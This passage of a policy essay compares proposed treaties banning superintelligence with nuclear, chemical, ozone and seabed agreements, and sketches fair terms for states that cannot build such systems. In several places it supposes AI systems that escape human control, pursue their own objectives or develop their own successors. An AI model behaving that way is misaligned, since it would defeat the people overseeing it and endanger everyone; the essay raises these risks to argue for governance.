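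The critic would also ask who decides when the ban ends. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once there is a long record of success in alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, and a globally monitored project to continue development. Their draft would let the United States and China authorise training above the limit for work they considered safe, though its core duty would still forbid superintelligence. But if the two powers chose to build superintelligence together and keep the ban on everyone else, no body within the treaty could overrule them.

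*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree, before either wins the race to superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. They would need to agree beforehand because the winner would no longer have an incentive to share. But a country with no chance of winning has nothing comparable to offer, so the two powers could insure each other and leave it out.

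The owners of a monopoly on superintelligence could offer other countries money and finished products in return for obedience, and threaten those that tried to build their own systems. This could be much worse than the nuclear order. Export controls slowed India's reactors and rockets, but India developed both. A monopoly on superintelligence could give its owners control over invention in medicine, energy and weapons at once, and other states might never catch up.

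Some lock-in already happens on a smaller scale. Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which investment gives the leading countries more influence over AI standards, and that influence strengthens their economic position. The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) reports that some politicians and technology leaders suspect AI companies of wanting rules that entrench their dominance or make their own executives the gatekeepers.

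There is little sign that Washington and Beijing are planning a joint monopoly. Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and the US–China dialogue covers incidents and risks, not a shared project. But the fear of a joint monopoly has a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together while they were enemies. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, urged Trump and Xi to reach a bilateral accord modelled on the Cold War's non-proliferation treaties. That may be the quickest way to get limits, but it is also the arrangement other states have most reason to distrust.

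### No permitted owners

Supporters of a uniform ban reply that it would give nobody the right to own superintelligence, whereas the NPT recognises five states with nuclear weapons. The ban would also hold back the leaders most. In the example, the ceiling deprives A of 100 points of growth and C of none, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

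Equal wording answers much of the complaint about hierarchy, but it is not enough. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, and a superintelligence ban without the United States and China would likewise bind mostly countries that could not have built superintelligence. Even if both joined, other states might resent how they ran the ban. The website draft handles this much better than the November report, although Washington and Beijing may be more willing to accept the report.

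The ban would have a large advantage over the NPT because nobody has superintelligence yet, so it would not need an exemption like the one for the five nuclear arsenals. But if a state built superintelligence before the ban took effect, the ban would protect that state's monopoly unless it agreed to give the system up.

The nuclear comparison is less useful for setting the threshold. A nuclear test is a recognisable event, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the right limit will change as methods improve. Both drafts therefore let the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, after which the council decides whether to keep them. States could use the power to change the limits to hold back a competitor, and that risk is greater if two leading states control the council.

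Private companies also make the comparison less exact. Governments own nuclear weapons and can make promises about them directly, but a ban on superintelligence would depend on the United States and China controlling their own companies. A company that lobbied for licences might be protecting its market, but a ban for everyone would also stop that company from building the superintelligence it was pursuing.

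Some campaigners want both kinds of rule. In *Statement*, a response to the UN speeches, Future of Life Institute head Aguirre (2026) called for licensing and for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Licences need not favour incumbents if any company can qualify. The halt would mostly burden the leaders, because few others are close to doing this work.

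### A danger to everyone

Another reply is that extinction would not spare the country that built the superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* contrasts nuclear weapons, which people control, with systems that could pursue their own objectives. If a superintelligence did that, an American one would be as dangerous to Kenya as a Chinese one. Nye defended the nuclear rules partly because new arsenals endanger third parties, but he still had to explain why five states could keep theirs. No country could claim to be a safe owner of a superintelligence that nobody could control.

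*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that rival leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to cheat on a treaty, because the race is a "race to suicide". But it concedes that a government might take the risk if it believed superintelligence had a 95 per cent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It considers those odds far too optimistic.

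Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, which is closer to those odds. The reply is therefore most persuasive to governments that share MIRI's much more pessimistic view. A government that expects its engineers to keep control will still see the ban as a limit on its own power or on someone else's.

Shared danger also does not guarantee equal enforcement. The website cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for limited force against a country that defies a ban. Critics of the nuclear order cite the same strike as one of its worst double standards. A coalition led by the United States and China might attack a data centre in a weaker country, but hardly any state would dare attack one in Virginia. The rule could therefore apply to every country and still leave only some in fear of being bombed.

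Even so, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that "all humanity loses" unless the superpowers work together against the danger of AI escaping human control. Critics of a two-power deal have no good answer to this, because other states can refuse to let Washington and Beijing write the rules alone but cannot stop superintelligence without their cooperation.

### States that cannot win

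The last reply is that countries with no chance of building superintelligence have the most to gain from a ban. To illustrate with invented numbers again, suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, extinction is worth −100 to every state, and the chance of extinction is 10 per cent if anybody builds superintelligence. A losing state that survives receives 5 from the winner. A ban is worth 0 to everyone.

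A has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5), or about 37, to A. C cannot win, so a race is worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 5, or −5.5, to C. A therefore prefers to race, while C prefers the ban. C would prefer a race only if it expected the winner to give it more than about 11.

So a ban appeals most to countries that cannot make it happen. A would agree to one if it took extinction more seriously. If A gave extinction a payoff of −1,000 instead of −100, racing would be worth about −53 to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the superpowers in more detail and finds that a moratorium need not go against a state's self-interest, although the conditions for one currently look limited.

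As with North in the nuclear example, C's interest in a ban is a good reason for it to sign but does not show that the terms are fair. That interest also weakens C's leverage, because the leaders know that C would accept poor terms rather than have no ban.

C may also have to give up more than most NPT members did, because it wants AI for its schools, farms and hospitals. MIRI's drafts would preserve much of that access, because people could keep using existing models and ask for exemptions for medical and other safe uses. The burden would be heavier for countries that wanted to train their own large models. India, Brazil and the Gulf states might reasonably think that a ban both protected them from superintelligence and made them more dependent on foreign AI.

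Governments' behaviour so far fits this, though the evidence is limited. South Africa and Kenya joined the September call for control, while India did not. By late October, PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) counted more than 30 leaders in support. The call is for oversight and testing, so these governments have not yet had to decide whether they would accept a ban.

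## What terms could make a restriction on superintelligence fair?

Countries that cannot build superintelligence have good reason to sign a ban even on poor terms. States without nuclear weapons were in much the same position when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and after they made it permanent in 1995 they had little left to bargain with. Negotiators would therefore need to settle fair terms before the weaker states sign. They could learn from the gaps in the NPT's Article VI and from four other attempts to restrict or share a technology.

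### What Article VI left out

Article VI of the NPT sets no deadline for nuclear disarmament and no measure of progress, so governments can argue indefinitely over whether a given cut is enough. It also requires no inspections and sets no penalty if the five nuclear-weapon states stop disarming.

Rules for AI could easily repeat these faults. Like the NPT, the 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is precise about what states must give up but vague about what they get in return. It limits training to exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, but its article on sharing the benefits of safe AI names no sum, date or recipient. States would also "pursue in good faith negotiations on effective measures" to end an AI arms race, which is almost the wording of Article VI but leaves out "at an early date".

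A ban that expired unless its members renewed it would give the weaker states less leverage than they had under the NPT before 1995, because the nuclear powers wanted their treaty to continue. In the earlier example of a race to superintelligence, the leader A gained about 37 points from racing, and C, which could not win, lost 5.5. Letting the ban lapse would therefore hurt C and benefit A. To have leverage, C needs to be able to withhold something that A wants.

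### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, a new international authority would start by taking control of the world's uranium. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge only after the authority's controls were working. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation.

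Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the bomb, destroy existing ones within three months and work out the controls afterwards. Each side's plan put the first risk on the other. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own, and Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. At the end of the year the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

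A superintelligence treaty could divide the risk more evenly, because the leading country could stop training without destroying anything and start again if the others broke their word. Going first would therefore be much less risky than it was for the Americans in 1946.

### Chemical weapons: one rule with dates

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids every member to make, keep or use chemical weapons. States that already had them were not exempt. They had to destroy 1 per cent of their main stocks within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten. They also had to pay for the destruction and for the inspectors who monitored it.

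Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia and the United States, which held most of them, missed even an extended deadline of 2012, but both kept destroying their stocks until they finished, Russia in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The deadline let everyone see how late they were. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for nuclear disarmament, so nobody can say how late the nuclear powers are.

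Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also penalise one another. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. The penalty was mild for gassing civilians, but the NPT has no equivalent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects peaceful trade in chemicals, but developing countries object that a group of mostly Western suppliers coordinates its own export controls outside the treaty. A more serious limit on the precedent is that the possessors no longer much valued the weapons they gave up. Congress ordered the destruction of the ageing American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. The leading AI states, by contrast, still want the superintelligence that a ban would deny them.

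### The ozone layer: more time and money for latecomers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had used nearly all of them, and the protocol bound these countries first. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to comply.

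China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they saw no reason to pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, and both countries joined within two years. Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on the fund's executive committee.

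The 1990 amendment also makes the link that the NPT lacks, by recognising that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on money and technology reaching them. If a country cannot comply because this support has not arrived, it can notify the other members, who may not start proceedings against it until they have considered its case.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. But it had advantages that a superintelligence treaty would lack, since manufacturers could sell substitutes and rich countries wanted to protect their own people from skin cancer. A grace period would also be far more dangerous in AI. Ten extra years of using refrigerator gas did limited harm, but a state might need only one extra year to build superintelligence. Latecomers could safely have more time for paperwork, such as registers of chips, but not to comply with the ban itself.

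### The seabed: shared benefits that shrank

In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that nobody should own the minerals on the deep ocean floor. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared them the "common heritage of mankind" and set up an International Seabed Authority to manage them. A company that wanted to mine would have to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise. This works like letting one person cut a cake and another choose, and it protects a party that knows less about the sites. Companies would also have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms.

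President Reagan refused to sign the treaty, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out. In 1994, governments tried to bring in the industrial countries by dropping the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. They also reserved a council seat that would go to the United States if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States never has, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law. The Authority had not yet finished its rules for commercial mining, so it had no profits to share.

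Developing countries had won good terms on paper and then traded most of them away for participation. They could at least bargain, because nobody was mining yet. A state with a working superintelligence would not need to bargain, so the parties would have to agree on ownership before anyone built one.

### A model clause beside Article VI

The terms sketched below apply these lessons. A "developer state" is any party whose territory or companies hold more than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Only the United States and China would qualify today, according to the ifo institute's estimate of each region's share.

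| | Article VI | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | All parties must "pursue negotiations in good faith" | No party shall build superintelligence or allow anyone to build it. Developer states shall stop all training above the agreed limit on the day they sign. |
| **Dates** | "At an early date" for ending the arms race, none for disarmament | Developer states shall declare their large computing centres within 120 days. Other parties have two years but must declare newly imported chips on arrival. |
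| **Inspection** | None of the five's disarmament | Inspectors have the same rights in every party. No party may vote on an inspection of its own sites. |
| **Benefits** | None, though Article IV covers peaceful technology | Parties that pass inspection have a right to buy computing power and use approved AI models. Developer states pay a fixed yearly share into a fund. |
| **Failure** | No consequence | A developer state that misses a date or payment may install no new AI chips until it complies. The ban still binds everyone. |
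| **Renewal** | None, though Article X required one vote, in 1995 | Developer states' permission to install new chips ends after five years unless a majority of the other parties renews it. |
| **Ending the ban** | Not covered | Two-thirds of all parties, including every developer state, must agree. The parties would then jointly own any project to build superintelligence. |

The list of developer states would change as the chips moved. The NPT's cutoff date fixed its two classes permanently, whereas a country could change its result on the Montreal Protocol's 0.3-kilogram test. Counting chips that companies own abroad would stop a leading country from escaping its duties by building in the Gulf. The rule on imported chips would stop companies from moving their data centres to countries with more time to report.

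The leaders' halt would begin when the treaty is signed rather than ratified, because ratification can take years. States can agree to apply part of a treaty provisionally, though an American president might have trouble binding private companies this way without a new law.

The penalty concerns chips because it has to hurt the leaders without ending the ban or switching off models that foreign hospitals use. Even under a ban, leaders would want new chips to run their existing models for more customers. Other states could help enforce the penalty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making advanced chips can be performed by only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. American companies depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from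 the Netherlands. However, Taiwan might not dare to refuse the United States, which protects it. The penalty would also work less well against China, which is developing its own chip industry.

The five-year vote gives the weaker states a recurring threat they could carry out without ending the ban. If they refused to renew, the leaders would lose growth.

The rule for ending the ban borrows from the Montreal Protocol, whose members can adjust its limits only by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrial countries. In a treaty with 190 parties, the United States and China would need 125 others to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Either could also veto the decision, which should reassure each that the other parties could not vote to help its rival.

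Joint ownership is the least tested of these terms. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes something close to it, with states developing very high-risk AI only in an international joint laboratory. The convention would forbid AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until safety measures were sufficient. Equal ownership would mean little if engineers from two countries ran the laboratory and took what they learned home. The cut-and-choose rule used for the seabed might help if the leaders had to divide the project's computing power into equal halves and the other parties chose which half to control.

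### What the existing drafts offer

The superintelligence treaties that campaigners have drafted already contain some of these terms, though none contains them all.

Scher and colleagues use the same 120 days for declaring large chip clusters, and owners would have to update the register every 90 days. They also model their challenge inspections, which let one party demand a check on another's suspected site, on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, but their draft requires both the United States and China to consent. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories. Their council also decides by consensus whether a party has broken the agreement, so neither power could be found in violation unless it agreed. The related draft on the website If Anyone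 Builds It lets a simple majority of its larger council approve an inspection, which is fairer.

The drafts also differ on who would see developers' information. A developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to give the authorities its training code and supervised access to its data. Under the website draft, the international agency would keep this information confidential unless it found a violation. Scher and colleagues would have their technical body pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing. They expect, realistically, that both governments will insist on making their own checks. But a start-up in São Paulo would in effect be disclosing its work to the governments of its largest competitors.

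The drafts offer few benefits. Members of the website's treaty could normally buy chips from one another, but only voluntary contributions would fund the development of safe uses of AI. Scher and colleagues make the council's members pay the regular budget, which puts the cost on the leaders. They mention access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join, and economic sanctions where stronger incentives are needed.

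Under the website draft, any party can block an amendment by voting against it, so even a non-developer such as Fiji could keep the ban in place alone. But a majority of the council can raise the training limits without an amendment, and two-thirds can authorise larger training runs for work that the agency's head considers safe. The countries leading in AI and a few allies could therefore loosen the practical limits while the formal ban on superintelligence remained.

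The 2023 draft is the only one that would take away the leaders' head start. It forbids states to train, possess or use any system above its main limit. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the same figure by the middle of 2025. Many are open, so nobody could recall every copy. The draft would also let an international agency lift the moratorium once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. It leaves the question of who would control that agency to later talks in good faith.

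### Plans for sharing the benefits

Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would carry out inspections and promote research, access and benefit-sharing. A separate agreement would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. This resembles the NPT's exchange of inspections for peaceful technology, though advanced chips are much scarcer than peaceful nuclear technology. The arrangement would be fairer if suppliers also had to sell to countries that met the standards. Otherwise, chip exporters could keep adding conditions, as nuclear exporters did after their customers had accepted full inspections.

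Other proposals work through the United Nations. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (January 2026) recommends a framework agreement that would combine common testing of frontier models with fair access to AI's benefits, with details in annexes that governments could negotiate. The UN secretary-general has reported on "innovative voluntary financing" for training and equipment in poorer countries, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The conference also argues that export controls make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. As a Chinese-led organisation it has an interest in saying so, but India's long refusal to join the nuclear order makes the claim plausible.

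Governments can easily promise voluntary contributions and later stop them. The Montreal fund instead assesses what each industrial country owes. A 1 per cent levy on private AI investment in the United States and China would have raised about $3 billion in 2025 (0.01 × $298.3 billion), the sum António Guterres wanted for his global AI fund. The levy could raise that much every year, but American investors would have paid about 96 per cent of the 2025 total. Washington would fairly object that the levy missed the Chinese state's own spending, so a charge on each advanced chip might work better.

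*The Essential Convergence* (2026), by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, argues that countries with large markets, public contracts or digital infrastructure, including poorer ones, can already set safety conditions for any AI sold to them, even if they build no frontier models. It calls this "demand-side governance". According to ICT4Peace, speakers at the Geneva launch suggested that countries of the Global South could also use their minerals as leverage.

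The group proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes it as a set of minimum safeguards with no central global regulator, aimed at AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or escapes human control for good. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists its five parts:

- an accord on unacceptable uses
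- common standards for identifying and managing extreme risks
- an exchange for reporting incidents, including near misses
- an international insurance facility, whose insurers would demand safety standards before covering a risky system
- a "two-key" launch for the most dangerous scientific models, which would need approval from both the developer and an independent body

The second key could give non-developers real power if they helped to choose who held it. Market power is less useful against a bid for superintelligence. Brazil can refuse to buy an unsafe product, but a company training a superintelligence in secret doesn't need Brazilian customers, and the system could harm Brazil without being sold there. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, also suggested that countries treat a model as high-risk at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which is at least a hundred times the limit in the draft treaties.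 The Compact would therefore work better alongside a ban than in place of one.

### Sharing without spreading the danger

Shared technology can help a state break the rules it accepted in exchange, as when India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. With AI, the risk depends on what countries share. A government with a model's weights can retrain it into something stronger, which a customer who only uses the model over the internet cannot easily do.

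A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at full speed, would pass the drafts' forbidden threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so chips for poorer countries would need the same monitoring as chips in Virginia or Shanghai. The monitoring is easier to accept when every country is inspected equally.

Access over the internet is safer to share but easier to cut off, as foreign users of American models learned in June 2026. A treaty could let a supplier suspend a faulty model for all its users but forbid it from cutting off only foreigners. It could also fund well-paid local jobs alongside data centres. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top AI research talent moves abroad, so a data centre without such jobs might mostly serve foreign companies.

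### Would the leaders accept?

The leading countries could refuse, as the United States refused the terms for seabed mining. But some terms would be easy for them to accept. The United States and China would insist on inspecting each other anyway, so extending the same rules to everyone would add no new intrusion for them. The United States and Britain made a similar concession on inspections to West Germany in 1967. Payments into a fund would also be small compared with what their companies spend.

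The United States and China would much more strongly resist giving other countries votes over their chips and over ending the ban. Some evidence suggests the two powers can agree on extreme risks. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. But an agreement to deny models to others is little evidence that either power would accept limits that third countries could enforce.

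If negotiators cannot get everything, they should give up the five-year vote on chips before the equal inspections or the vote on ending the ban. The inspections protect every country while the ban lasts. Nobody could reverse a decision to end the ban, and weaker states would have no later chance to demand a vote on it.

The leaders might also sign and then fail to pay, as they failed to carry out much of the 1995 package. A penalty on chips would help, but it would be simpler to collect the money first. The two years that other parties have to declare their computing centres could begin only when the first payment reached the fund. Latecomers would then risk little by waiting, though a late payment would not entitle them to build superintelligence.

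### Fair terms and fast progress

Fair treaties have often taken a long time. The conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention met from 1973 to 1982, and the convention took effect only in 1994. Negotiators worked on the chemical weapons treaty in Geneva for more than a decade.

Delaying an agreement makes it harder to enforce, because as training methods improve, inspectors must monitor ever smaller clusters to get the same protection. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the drafts' limit of 16 advanced chips would have to fall to about five after one more year of unrestricted research, and to fewer than two after two years. Inspectors would then have to monitor small laboratories and perhaps individuals, many of them in the poorer countries that the negotiations were supposed to protect.

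The ozone negotiators moved faster by finishing the protocol within a year of starting formal talks and adding the fund three years later. Developing countries could press for the fund because China and India had not yet joined and the members needed them. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly combines measures that states could apply immediately with a structure they could adapt later. It proposes that a network of government AI safety institutes supervise audits, with power to pause dangerous development. Kenya helped found the institutes' international network in 2024, but most African countries do not belong to it, so the first version would leave them relying on inspectors from other countries.

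Binding the leaders first would also leave time for wider negotiations. The United States and China could agree between themselves to stop training above the limit, without waiting for 190 governments. The next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up, roughly as long as the superpowers and their allies took to draft most of the NPT. During that time, the other states could negotiate access, inspections and votes without racing against the two most advanced programmes.

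The United States and China might get used to running the ban alone. To prevent this, their agreement could include a date by which it must become a wider treaty. Other states should also wait before promising to trace chips or admit American and Chinese inspectors. The two powers would need this help as companies in those states caught up, and the states could still ask for something in return.
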